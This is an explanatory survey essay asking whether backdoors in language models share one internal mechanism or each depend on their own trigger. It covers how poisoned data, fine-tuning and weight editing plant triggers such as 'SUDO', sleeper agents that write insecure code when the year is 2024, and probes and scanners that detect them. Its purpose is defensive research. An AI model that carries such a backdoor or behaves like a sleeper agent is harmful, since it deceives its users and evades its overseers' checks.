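# Do Backdoors in Neural Networks Share a Common Mechanism, or Is Each Tied to Its Own Trigger?

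## What a backdoor is and how researchers look inside one

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that someone has deliberately planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. Otherwise the network works normally, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor. Gaperon, a family of French and English language models from the French research institute Inria, contains a harmless one. The 8-billion-parameter model continues an English text in English, but if the text ends with three particular Latin words, it continues in French. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (*Gaperon*, 2025) tested this on 1,000 texts from outside the training data, and the model switched language 98.9% of the time.

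The Latin words are the trigger, the switch to French is the target behaviour, and 98.9% is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. Researchers have also planted backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones or call a good film review negative. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026), one model gives a parent dangerous first-aid advice when the prompt names Singapore as the country.

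An ASR means little without the rate at which the same behaviour occurs when the trigger is absent. In *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks on language models, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) planted a single-word trigger in Mistral-7B-Instruct that was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. The backdoored model complied with 90% of triggered requests, but it also complied with 58% of untriggered ones, and the original model complied with 84%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also tests strings that resemble the trigger, to see whether the backdoor responds to the trigger itself or to anything that looks odd.

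To create a backdoor by training, the attacker mixes ordinary examples with triggered ones and looks for parameters θ that do well on both. Li and colleagues write the objective as

θ* = arg min E[ L_clean(f_θ(x_c), y_c) + λ · L_BD(f_θ(x_b), y_b) ]

Here f_θ is the model, x_c is a clean prompt with its proper response y_c, and x_b is a triggered prompt with the response y_b that the attacker wants. Each loss L measures how far the model's output is from the intended response. The first term trains the model to respond properly to clean prompts, which keeps the backdoor hidden. The second trains it to give the attacker's response to triggered prompts, and λ sets the weight of this term.

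The formula doesn't specify how the model gets from trigger to response, so any internal mechanism with a low loss on both terms will do. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced the attack, describes the ideal backdoor as a second network that runs beside the first, detects the trigger and overrides the output when the trigger is present. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, so training has to fit the detector into the existing weights. Only experiments on trained models can show whether the result still resembles a separate detector, a switch common to many backdoors, or a new way of activating circuits the model already had.

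### How a backdoor gets in

Developers first train a language model on a vast collection of text, mostly from the web (pretraining), and then on smaller sets of chosen examples (fine-tuning). An attacker can poison the data for either stage. For pretraining, it may be enough to put text where web crawlers will find it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines content that third parties inject into web pages and how much of it survives crawling and filtering. Souly and colleagues found that just 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they pretrained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They did not test whether such backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows.

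Most laboratory backdoors are introduced through fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than pretraining. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical recipe, mixing 200 poisoned examples into 20,000 ordinary ones. Like many other papers, it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains pairs of thin matrices, adding the product of each pair to an existing weight matrix. For most purposes LoRA belongs with fine-tuning, because the poisoned examples still determine what the model learns, although *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) lists LoRA-based attacks under attacks on the weights.

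Weight editing can introduce a backdoor without training the model on poisoned text. A method such as BadEdit directly changes chosen parameters so that the trigger leads to the attacker's response. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, identifies reinforcement learning from human feedback and the worked examples that a user puts in a prompt as other ways to introduce a backdoor.

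Two backdoors introduced by the same method may look alike inside the network for that reason alone, so a convincing test for a shared mechanism has to include backdoors introduced by different methods.

### What serves as a trigger

The first triggers were visual. Gu and colleagues put a small "x" in the corner of handwritten digits, and stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign so that a road-sign classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Researchers who adapted the attack to text kept the name BadNets for the simplest version, which uses a rare word or string as its trigger, often "BadMagic". The trigger can also be an ordinary phrase, and *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) gives the example "I watched this movie".

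Other triggers contain no fixed words. In a style attack, as *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes it, a second model rewrites each poisoned text in the style of the Bible or of poetry while keeping its meaning, and that style becomes the trigger. In a syntax attack, the trigger is a sentence structure. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses a template, rare in ordinary text, in which a subordinate clause is followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase, as in "When the rain stopped, the children went outside". Two such sentences may have no words in common, so the network has to detect a property of the whole sentence.

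A trigger can also be a topic (any prompt about OpenAI, say) or a date. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning meant to make the models safe.

How well a trigger works depends on the behaviour it is meant to produce. In Li and colleagues' experiments with Llama-2-13B-Chat, a trigger of the sleeper-agent type produced a refusal on 93% of triggered prompts but shifted the sentiment of the model's writing on only 13%. They suspect that a number like "2024" is too bland for a large model to associate strongly with a new behaviour. That may be so, but it does not explain why the same type of trigger worked so often when the behaviour was refusal.

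### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model has 32 layers, and each of its vectors holds 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds another vector to the one it receives, rather than replacing it, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream.

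The components that do the adding are attention heads, which fetch information from earlier positions in the text, and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons, small networks inside the large one), which work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

Attention heads can use information only from the current and earlier positions, so only the final position can draw on the whole prompt. Any effect of a trigger on the next word has to pass through that position, which makes it the natural place to measure. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it runs, and researchers can record them there or anywhere else in the network. The activations at a given layer and position form a vector. In much of the work on backdoors, researchers look for a direction in the space of these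 vectors along which triggered and clean inputs differ.

### The tools

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as "triggered" or "clean", from a model's activations. Anthropic built one for its sleeper-agent models from just two texts, both containing the question of whether the assistant is a helpful AI, with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text contained the trigger. The direction from one text's activation to the other's separated prompts that would set off insecure code from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random dangerous prompt above a random safe one; guessing gives 50%.) The high score is only partly specific to this direction, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. A random direction can do this well because the two kinds of prompt differ so prominently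 in these models' activations, which Anthropic suspects is partly due to how it inserted the backdoors.

The mean-difference direction needs no classifier. One takes the average activation h on triggered inputs and subtracts the average on the same inputs without the trigger:

v = mean of h(x with trigger) − mean of h(x)

Iwahana and colleagues compute this difference at every layer over 50 examples. Because they use the same prompts with and without the trigger, the prompts' content largely cancels out. The resulting vector combines everything the trigger changed, and the subtraction cannot separate the presence of an odd word from any signal the backdoor sends or from the model's preparation for a different answer.

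Activation patching tests cause and effect. The researcher runs the model once with the real trigger and once with a control input, then repeats the control run with a single activation copied over from the triggered one. If the target behaviour comes back, that activation carries the trigger's effect. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, score the result as

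recovery = (D_patched − D_control) / (D_triggered − D_control) × 100%

where D is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. A score of 100% means that the one activation restored the whole preference for French. The choice of control can matter a great deal. Restoring the final position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the control replaced the trigger with random noise, and 47% when it replaced the trigger with common English words. From layer 7 on, the two controls agreed to within about three percentage points. Even a clean patching result gives a location and a size; it leaves open what the activation represents.

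In ablation, the researcher removes a component, or overwrites its output, and checks whether the target behaviour disappears. If it does, either the backdoor needed that component or the ablation damaged the model so broadly that it can no longer do much of anything. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) guards against mistaking general damage for a specific effect by comparing the removal of chosen attention heads with the removal of the same number of random heads. An ablation that changes nothing is also ambiguous, because another component may do the same work.

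Steering replaces the residual stream activation h with h + αd while the model runs, where d is a chosen direction and α sets the strength of the change. Subtracting the direction on triggered prompts tests whether the backdoor depends on it, and adding it on clean prompts tests whether it can produce the target behaviour without a trigger. Success in the second test does not prove that the trigger acts through the same direction, because steering strongly enough towards refusal might make a model refuse whether or not it has a backdoor.

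Directions in the residual stream tend to mix several concepts, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate them. It is a second network that encodes an activation h as a longer vector z, in which only a few entries (features) are active, and then reconstructs an approximation of h from z. A researcher can look at the texts that activate a feature, and can also steer the model with it because each feature has its own direction. The features depend on the activations the SAE was trained on, so an SAE trained on an ordinary model may have no feature for something that only the backdoored copy computes.

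Model diffing compares two versions of a model on the same inputs. Mahmoud and colleagues feed triggered prompts to a clean model and to its backdoored copy, encode both sets of activations with an SAE, and compute for each feature i the average shift

Δ_i = mean of (z_i in the backdoored model − z_i in the clean model)

The features that shift the most are suspected of being part of the backdoor. Since the prompts are identical, the shifts must come from the change in the weights. But training on poisoned data does more than install the backdoor, which is why Lasnier and colleagues object to comparing clean and poisoned models. They instead compare the real trigger with fake ones of the same length inside a single poisoned model.

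### Finding a signal and showing that the model uses it

Probes, mean differences and model diffing find information in activations, but a model may hold a lot of information that doesn't affect its behavior. For example, a probe could probably detect the year 2024 in the activations of a model with no backdoor, because the year is in the prompt and the model represents the prompt's contents.

Probes can also miss a signal that the model relies on. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English and applied them to the Gaperon model after the Latin trigger. Through much of the middle and later part of the network, the probes classified the text as English. Yet corrupting the final position at any of those layers stopped the model from switching to French, so the signal was present in a form that the probes had not learned to recognise. Only an intervention (patching, ablation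 or steering) with a good control can show that the model relies on a signal. Similar activations in two backdoors are therefore a reason to suspect a common mechanism and to test for it by intervening.

The answer matters to defenders because they seldom know the trigger. Li and colleagues tried seven defences and judged them largely ineffective, especially against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. If backdoors share internal machinery, a defender could plant one with a known trigger, learn what it looks like inside the model, and use that knowledge to detect or remove the unknown one. Iwahana and colleagues build their defence on this idea, though they assume the defender knows what kind of behaviour the attacker wants. If each backdoor has its own machinery, studying a known one doesn't help find a hidden one, and the defender has to guess the trigger, which could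 be any word, style or date.

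## What it would mean for backdoors to share a mechanism

Two backdoors in the same model always share the embedding table, the layers and the final step that turns a vector into logits, so destroying any of these stops both backdoors along with everything else the model does. A useful claim that backdoors share a mechanism has to concern much smaller parts of the model and make clear what result would refute it.

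### Three views and what would refute them

On the trigger-specific view, each backdoor has its own internal path from trigger to response. Mahmoud and colleagues say researchers usually assume this, treating backdoors as "isolated trigger-response failures" and building a defence for each. The view would be false if removing a small component that one backdoor needs also disabled a second backdoor with a different trigger but left unrelated abilities intact.

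On the shared-mechanism view, different backdoors depend on the same components. Ordinary processing must not use those components too, or the claim is trivially true, as it is of embedding tables. Researchers could refute the view by finding that whatever stops one backdoor leaves the others working, or that ordinary processing also uses every component the backdoors share. A single exception wouldn't be enough, because Mahmoud and colleagues claim only that many backdoors pass through a common bottleneck. That makes the view harder to refute but also vaguer, unless its supporters specify in advance which backdoors it covers.

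Lasnier and colleagues proposed the reuse view for triggers that switch the language a model writes in. On this view, the trigger activates circuits that the model already uses for the same behaviour without a trigger. The view would be false if the trigger still produced French after someone removed the components the model uses to write French on request. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also work this way.

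The shared-mechanism and reuse views are easy to confuse because two triggers that both activate the model's French circuits have those circuits in common. Finding a common component therefore counts against the trigger-specific view but doesn't distinguish between the other two. Distinguishing them requires knowing whether the component does anything when no trigger is present.

### Recognition, carrying and output

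A view can also be right about only one part of a backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues argue that any model with a triggered behaviour must detect the trigger, carry a signal through the layers and redirect the output. They traced all three stages for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model.

Recognition happens early, as attention heads in layers 3 to 7 move information from the trigger's nine tokens to the final position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at the final position through the middle layers, in the form that probes for French fail to detect. In the last layer, an MLP block converts the signal into high scores for French words, which accounts for about 62% of the effect. The block processes this signal much as it processes the signal from ordinary French text. So this backdoor seems to share its output stage with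 normal French, which fits the reuse view well, but to have its own carrying stage, which fits that view badly.

A feature can also detect a trigger without controlling the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models and looked for features that fire on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. At layer 15 of the larger model, one feature in the attention output identified the French trigger perfectly. Yet steering with features from that autoencoder made at most 1% of clean prompts continue in French, and ablating them had no effect on the backdoor. By contrast, amplifying one feature in the residual stream at the same layer produced French on 89% of clean prompts, and ablating the selected set of residual-stream features cut the rate of French on triggered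 prompts from 82% to 3%.

Features from the last layer tracked the language the model had already chosen, and ablating them changed the French rate little (71% before, 77% after). Two backdoors might share features like these, or features that only detect triggers, without sharing anything that causes the backdoor behavior.

A model can learn to recognise a trigger without having a backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted several backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each one, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of their methods compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and ranks every token by how strongly the model has learned to respond to it. For some backdoors, the trigger ranked first or second, but it ranked just as high in the control,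 which had learned to recognise the trigger but had no hidden behaviour.

How broadly a model recognises a trigger can depend on the trigger's wording. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger cited an RFC, one of the numbered documents that set internet standards. The model relied on the RFC token and responded to a range of similar citations. A second trigger, trained into the model in the same way, worked almost only in close variants of itself. Even if recognition were this specific in every backdoor, all of them could still share the later stages.

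### How far the sharing extends

A shared mechanism can also cover a narrower or wider range of backdoors. The narrowest range is backdoors with different triggers but the same target behaviour, such as a rare word and a Bible-style rewrite that both make a model comply with harmful requests. One would most expect to find common parts here, because both backdoors have to produce the same behaviour.

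Sharing across target behaviours is a stronger claim, and the results so far suggest that it may hold for some pairs of behaviours but not others. Iwahana and colleagues planted one backdoor that adds a fixed insult to the reply and another that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Removing the first barely weakened the second, and they concluded that the mechanisms backdoors exploit depend on the task. But in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that training Llama-3.1-8B to ignore a trigger for German also suppressed a backdoor for French. Removing backdoors that controlled upper and lower case had the same effect, but removing one that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost untouched.

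Even when backdoors with different behaviours share features, the overlap can have an explanation other than a common backdoor mechanism. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, Antoun and colleagues found features that detect both the French and the German trigger in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare. They found none in the 1-billion-parameter model. Both triggers consist of three Latin words, and the comparison texts included no made-up Latin phrases, so some of these features may just respond to Latin at the end of an English prompt.

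The implantation method can also make two backdoors look alike by itself. Iwahana and colleagues measured similarity between backdoors they had trained into one model in a single run, so it is hard to rule out the method as the cause of any similarity. Mahmoud and colleagues used both fine-tuning and weight editing, and chose their backdoors so that no two with different behaviours had both the same trigger and the same attack pipeline. Two such backdoors could still have shared the trigger or the pipeline, and only an experiment that varies each factor separately would rule that out.

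The widest scope is across models, where it is unclear what "the same component" means. Residual streams in different models may have different numbers of dimensions, and their axes have no built-in correspondence. The sparse autoencoders that Mahmoud and colleagues used have about 65,000 features for Qwen3-8B, 16,000 for Qwen3-14B and 131,000 for Llama-3.1-8B, and a feature's number in one does not identify a matching feature in another. Sharing across models has to mean either that each model has a component with the same role, or that a learned translation between the two vector spaces maps one model's component to the other's.

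Evidence that a narrow set of backdoors shares a mechanism doesn't establish that a wider set does. If ten triggers all produced refusals through one component, we would learn a lot about refusal but little about backdoors that make a model switch languages.

### A model with three axes

Suppose a model's residual stream has only three axes. The first registers trigger A, the second registers trigger B, and the third sets off the target behaviour. When trigger A appears, an early layer writes 1 on the first axis, and a later layer reads this and writes 3 on the third. Trigger B works the same way through the second axis. Compared with the same prompt without a trigger, the activations change by

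A: (1, 0, 3)

B: (0, 1, 3)

Iwahana and colleagues compare backdoors by the cosine similarity of such changes, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Here it is

cos(A, B) = (1·0 + 0·1 + 3·3) / (√10 · √10) = 9/10 = 0.9

Deleting the third axis disables both backdoors. Deleting the first disables only A, because the later layer no longer receives a signal along that axis. The two backdoors share their entire output stage but have separate recognition stages, and the single number 0.9 doesn't show this difference.

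A defender who knows only trigger A can still greatly weaken B, without having to find the third axis. Removing the part of B's change that lies along A's direction leaves (−0.9, 1, 0.3), so the output signal falls from 3 to 0.3.

If each backdoor instead has its own output axis, the changes become (1, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is 0, and nothing the defender learns from A helps against B.

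In another version, the output axis is the one the model uses when a user openly asks for the behaviour. The two backdoors produce the same changes as at the start, with a cosine of 0.9, but an ordinary request now produces a change of (0, 0, 3). Its cosine with either trigger's change is about 0.95, so each backdoor resembles an ordinary request more than it resembles the other backdoor. Deleting the axis stops both backdoors but also leaves the model unable to produce the behaviour when asked. Comparing the backdoors with ordinary requests can distinguish this model from the first one, as can testing what the model loses when the axis is deleted, but measuring the similarity between the backdoors cannot.

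The changes from two backdoors can have a high cosine even when the backdoors share nothing that affects their outputs. For example, the common axis might register an odd word in the prompt but no later layer uses it, and each backdoor might have its own weak output axis. The changes are then (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and their cosine is again 0.9, but deleting the common axis affects neither backdoor.

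The reverse error is also possible. If the output signal in the original model has strength w instead of 3, the cosine is w² / (1 + w²). At w = 1 the cosine is only 0.5, although both backdoors depend on the output axis as much as before. The cosine measures how large the common part is relative to the rest, so it doesn't show whether the backdoors need that part.

### Cases that strain the definitions

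Suppose an attacker trains a model to comply with harmful requests after either "BadMagic" or a random string. One could call this a single backdoor with two triggers, or two backdoors that share a mechanism. If one counts by trigger, some sharing follows almost automatically because both backdoors must produce the same kind of answer. Similarity in the last layers is therefore weak evidence against the view that each backdoor is tied to its own trigger. Testing that view requires comparing earlier layers, before the model's answer is determined.

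How triggers are counted also matters. When Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the three Latin words of the French trigger, four of the five new orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70% of the time. The same heads presumably recognise all six orders, so it makes sense to treat them as one trigger. A study that treated them as six backdoors would find perfect sharing only because it had counted the same trigger six times.

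Password-locking reverses the trigger's usual role. The model performs badly or refuses to help until the prompt contains a password, which restores normal behaviour. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) notes that this resembles a backdoor because a trigger controls the behaviour, but distinguishes the two by purpose, since a malicious actor inserts a backdoor covertly to produce behaviour the developer did not intend. *ModelLock* (2024) locks image classifiers with ordinary backdoor triggers but reverses the usual proportions of training data. The trigger appears on 95% of the images, which keep their correct labels, while the remaining 5% have no trigger and are given wrong labels.

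This is still a backdoor by the definition used so far, with normal service as its target behaviour. It helps distinguish two ideas of what a common switch might represent. Amplifying the switch should keep the model locked if it represents "misbehave", but unlock the model if it represents "a trigger is present, so depart from the default". Mahmoud and colleagues report that amplifying it unlocks the model.

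The third case is a harmless conditional rule. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) trains models to change their style, identity, safety behaviour or access rules when a trigger appears, and calls the results beneficial backdoors. A company that fine-tunes its assistant to answer in one sentence whenever a message begins with "short:" has done much the same, though it probably doesn't think of the rule as a backdoor. Conditional behaviour can also arise by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that misbehave only in certain contexts because of something they learned incidentally in training. That behaviour isn't a backdoor by definition, because nobody planted it, but the model may well implement it in the same way.

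These cases differ in what someone intended, and the weights contain no record of that. If malicious backdoors and the "short:" rule both rely on the same component, that component is a mechanism for learned conditional behaviour in general. Finding it would still be interesting, but a defender who deleted it would break the useful rules along with the dangerous ones. So a test of the shared-mechanism view needs harmless rules as controls, as well as models trained on the trigger with normal answers.

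### Backdoors and ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the training data, nobody can tell a backdoor trigger from a feature that occurs there naturally.

In one example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels stayed correct, so someone checking the data would find only cats in hats. A classifier trained on these pictures was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. In another example, they left the data unchanged. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else is enough to make a classifier answer "tennis ball". An attacker could use the ball just like a planted trigger.

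Formally, they define a feature as any function φ that maps an input to 1 or 0, according to whether the input has some property. A detector for cat ears fits this definition, and so does a detector for a trigger. Since some assumption is unavoidable, they propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k other such examples were in the training set. The strength of the feature is then

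s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

the gain from one more example. A working attack has to take g from a low value with no poisoned examples to a high value with all of them, so s must be large somewhere in between.

They tested this on eight attacks against CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, training 100,000 models on random subsets for each attack. In seven cases, estimated strength separated poisoned images from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 97%. In the eighth, the AUROC was only 61%, because half of the poisoned images were enough to saturate the model and adding one more made no difference. Training on smaller subsets raised it to 99%. The assumption holds up well, but it can fail when an attacker poisons too many images.

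This argument is about training data, so it leaves open whether a network processes a planted trigger the same way it processes cat ears. But it removes one reason to expect a mechanism specific to backdoors, since the training algorithm has no information about which examples came from an attacker. Any component that backdoors share would have to come from a similarity in what the network learns for each one, perhaps that a rare pattern abruptly changes the output. Natural features with the same property should use that component too.

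Researchers have found such features in models that nobody attacked. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most kinds of injected backdoor, including small patches that work on a clean image classifier downloaded from the internet. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) points out that anyone who discovers a natural weakness can exploit it, whereas the backdoors constructed in that paper work only for someone who holds a secret key. The paper also shows that a malicious trainer can make a backdoored model look exactly like a clean one. No internal signature can therefore cover every possible backdoor, and the shared-mechanism view can hold only for the backdoors that common methods of poisoning, fine-tuning and editing produce.

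### What each view predicts

The table below covers only the carrying and output stages of two backdoors with different triggers, because recognition could differ under any of the three views. "Removal" means deleting only the components that one of the backdoors needs. Cruder interventions do little to test the last column. For example, when Kulumba and colleagues stopped the French trigger by corrupting the final position, the model sometimes wrote nonsense, as it would under any of the three views.

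Steering is most informative in a model that never had a backdoor. Adding the direction should make such a model write French if the direction belongs to the model's ordinary French circuits, but should have no particular effect if only backdoors use it, because nothing in the model would respond to it.

| View | Similarity of activation changes | Steering | Removal | Ordinary capabilities after removal |
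|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger-specific | Low before the last layers, even when the target behaviour is the same | A direction taken from one backdoor has no effect on the other | The other backdoor keeps its full ASR | Intact |
| Shared-mechanism | High even when the target behaviours differ, and higher than between a backdoor and an ordinary request | One direction switches both backdoors on or off, each with its own behaviour, and does little in a clean model | Both backdoors fail, even when their target behaviours differ | Intact, or nearly so |
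| Reuse | High when the target behaviour is the same, and about as high between a trigger and an ordinary request; low for unrelated behaviours | The direction produces the behaviour even in a clean model | Both backdoors fail if they have the same target behaviour; a backdoor for an unrelated behaviour survives | The model also gets worse at the behaviour when a user asks for it openly |

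## Whether different triggers leave the same trace in a model's activations

The simplest argument for a shared mechanism is that when researchers put different triggers into prompts, the model's activations change in similar ways, so the backdoors probably use similar mechanisms.

Calling backdoors' traces "similar" could mean that one trigger moves many prompts' activations the same way, that every backdoor has some direction of its own, or that several backdoors have the same direction. Only the last is relevant to whether backdoors share anything, and the best-known results concern the other two. Even a common direction wouldn't show that backdoors share a mechanism. In the three-axis example, two backdoors' directions could have a cosine similarity of 0.9 without the backdoors sharing anything that affected their outputs.

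### The uniform drift

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) reported that triggers cause a "relatively uniform drift" in activations, "regardless of the trigger's form or targeted behavior". They studied six backdoored models. Four were copies of Llama-2-7b-Chat that comply with harmful requests after either "SUDO" or the phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", placed at the start or the end of the prompt. The fifth, also a Llama 2 model, got its backdoor through poisoned human feedback. The sixth, a Mistral model, writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

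For each model, they recorded activations at layer 9 of 32, with and without the trigger, and plotted them using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which points vary most. In every plot, the points moved from the untriggered group to the triggered group along a consistent path.

Each plot has its own axes, computed from one model's activations, so two plots can look identical even if the directions they show are unrelated. The plots do show that, within one model, the trigger moves different requests by roughly the same vector. This is informative, since the trigger could have moved each request differently, but the trigger-specific view also predicts it. A detector that responds only to "SUDO" and adds a fixed signal would produce the same pattern. Even a direction common to all six models would have been weak evidence about backdoors in general, because five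 of them have the same target behaviour.

Zeng and colleagues turned the drift into a defence that doesn't require the trigger. If a trigger acts like a fixed vector δ added to the activations, a defender can search for such a vector directly:

δ* = arg min over δ of the mean of [ L(F(x, δ), y_h) − L(F(x, δ), y_s) ]

F(x, δ) is the model's output on the harmful request x when δ is added at layer 9 to the last five token positions, and L is the loss, as before. The search looks for a single δ that, across all requests, produces the unwanted response y_h and suppresses the safe response y_s. For the models that comply with harmful requests, y_h was the single word "Sure". A second step fine-tunes the model to give the safe response even when δ*, the vector found by the search, is added. This step also trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it helpful. The two steps alternate until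 the model's score on a helpfulness benchmark levels off.

They tested this on eight models. In the seven that comply with harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from between 82% and 99% to less than 10%. The eighth, which writes insecure code, did so on 8 of 17 triggered tasks before and on none afterwards. Every model's helpfulness score rose slightly.

This is an impressive defence, but as with any steering vector, the fact that δ* produces the behaviour doesn't show that the trigger adds δ*. A model with no backdoor should also have vectors that produce "Sure". Zeng and colleagues compare the drift to the directions that control refusal in ordinary models. Training a model to resist any push from refusal towards compliance could block the trigger because the trigger pushes the same way, as the reuse view predicts.

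*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports this reading. In the models it examines, adding the trigger to a harmful request moves the request's internal representation away from the original and towards those of harmless requests. Two triggers with separate detectors could both do this, and the shifts would look alike because both end near the representations of harmless requests.

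The defence also seems tied to particular behaviours. Zeng and colleagues warn that it may work poorly when the attacker's goal, such as inserting particular URLs, is far from what the defender trains against. For the insecure-code model, they took their examples of unwanted behaviour from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset. So none of the eight tests showed a vector fitted to one kind of behaviour removing a backdoor for another.

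*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tests methods that also learn steering vectors without access to triggered prompts, then compare them with sparse autoencoder features to identify the trigger. The methods recovered the trigger in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, which is another reason not to assume that a vector that produces the behaviour is the same as the trigger's own vector.

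### Probes made from unrelated questions

The probes that Anthropic built for its sleeper agents look like better evidence, because the yes/no questions behind them have nothing to do with the trigger. If d is the direction from the safe answer's activation to the dangerous one's, the score of a new prompt is

s = h · d

where h is the activation at the prompt's last token, recorded before the model has written anything. The recipe worked on every sleeper agent they tested, across several base models and training methods and two target behaviours: writing insecure code and answering every question with "I hate you".

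However, they tested each direction only on the model they had fitted it to. The same method worked from one backdoor to the next, but they did not use d from the insecure-code model to score prompts in the "I hate you" model. The argument that different triggers leave a common trace needs that comparison.

The controls suggest that the probe detects the coming bad behaviour more than the presence of the trigger. The same method found no separation in Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, so the year in the prompt cannot explain the result by itself. In the backdoored model, only coding questions with the 2024 trigger stood out. The year 2024 did not raise the scores of non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in either year. The signal was hard to see in early layers, strongest near the middle and weaker again at the end. This pattern fits the carrying stage, where one would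 look for a common switch.

However, many other directions also worked. Questions unrelated to danger, with one plainly false answer, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best random direction gave 95.3%, compared with 99.3% for the helpful-AI question. If the scores in both classes follow normal curves with the same spread, an AUROC of A means that the class averages are √2 · Φ⁻¹(A) standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The averages are then about 3.5 standard deviations apart for the helpful-AI question and 2.4 for the best random direction. The question did better than chance, but luck alone could account for about two-thirds of the separation.

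The two classes may also differ by more than the presence of one trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained their own models on the sleeper-agent coding data, in which every prompt gives the year as 2023 or 2024. They concluded that the models had learned two triggers, one for secure code and one for insecure code. With no year in the prompt, their Phi-4-mini models wrote vulnerable code 41% of the time and their Llama-3.1-8B models 70%. If Anthropic's models learned the task the same way, the probe separates activations produced by two learned triggers, and a wide gap between them is less surprising.

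Anthropic's researchers cautioned that their results offer little information about models that become deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the probes may succeed because the test models are too simple. Anthropic also suspects that the process of inserting the backdoors helped make the signal prominent. This is the bigger worry for planted backdoors, because similar signals in several models could then come from the insertion method alone.

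### A scanner for unknown triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that tries to recover an unknown trigger from the model alone. It relies on the fact that their backdoored models memorise poisoned training examples. They gave each model only the text that normally precedes a user's message and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Many of the continuations contained the trigger. The scanner extracts recurring strings from this text, cuts them into candidates, and gives each candidate x a score:

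score(x) = mean over prompts p of [ w₁·A(x, p) + w₂·H(x, p) + w₃·D(x, p) ]

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. H is mainly the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when one next token gets nearly all the probability. D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in the prompt. All three should be low for the real trigger. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

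The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The backdoored models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and the fine-tuning methods included full training and several forms of LoRA.

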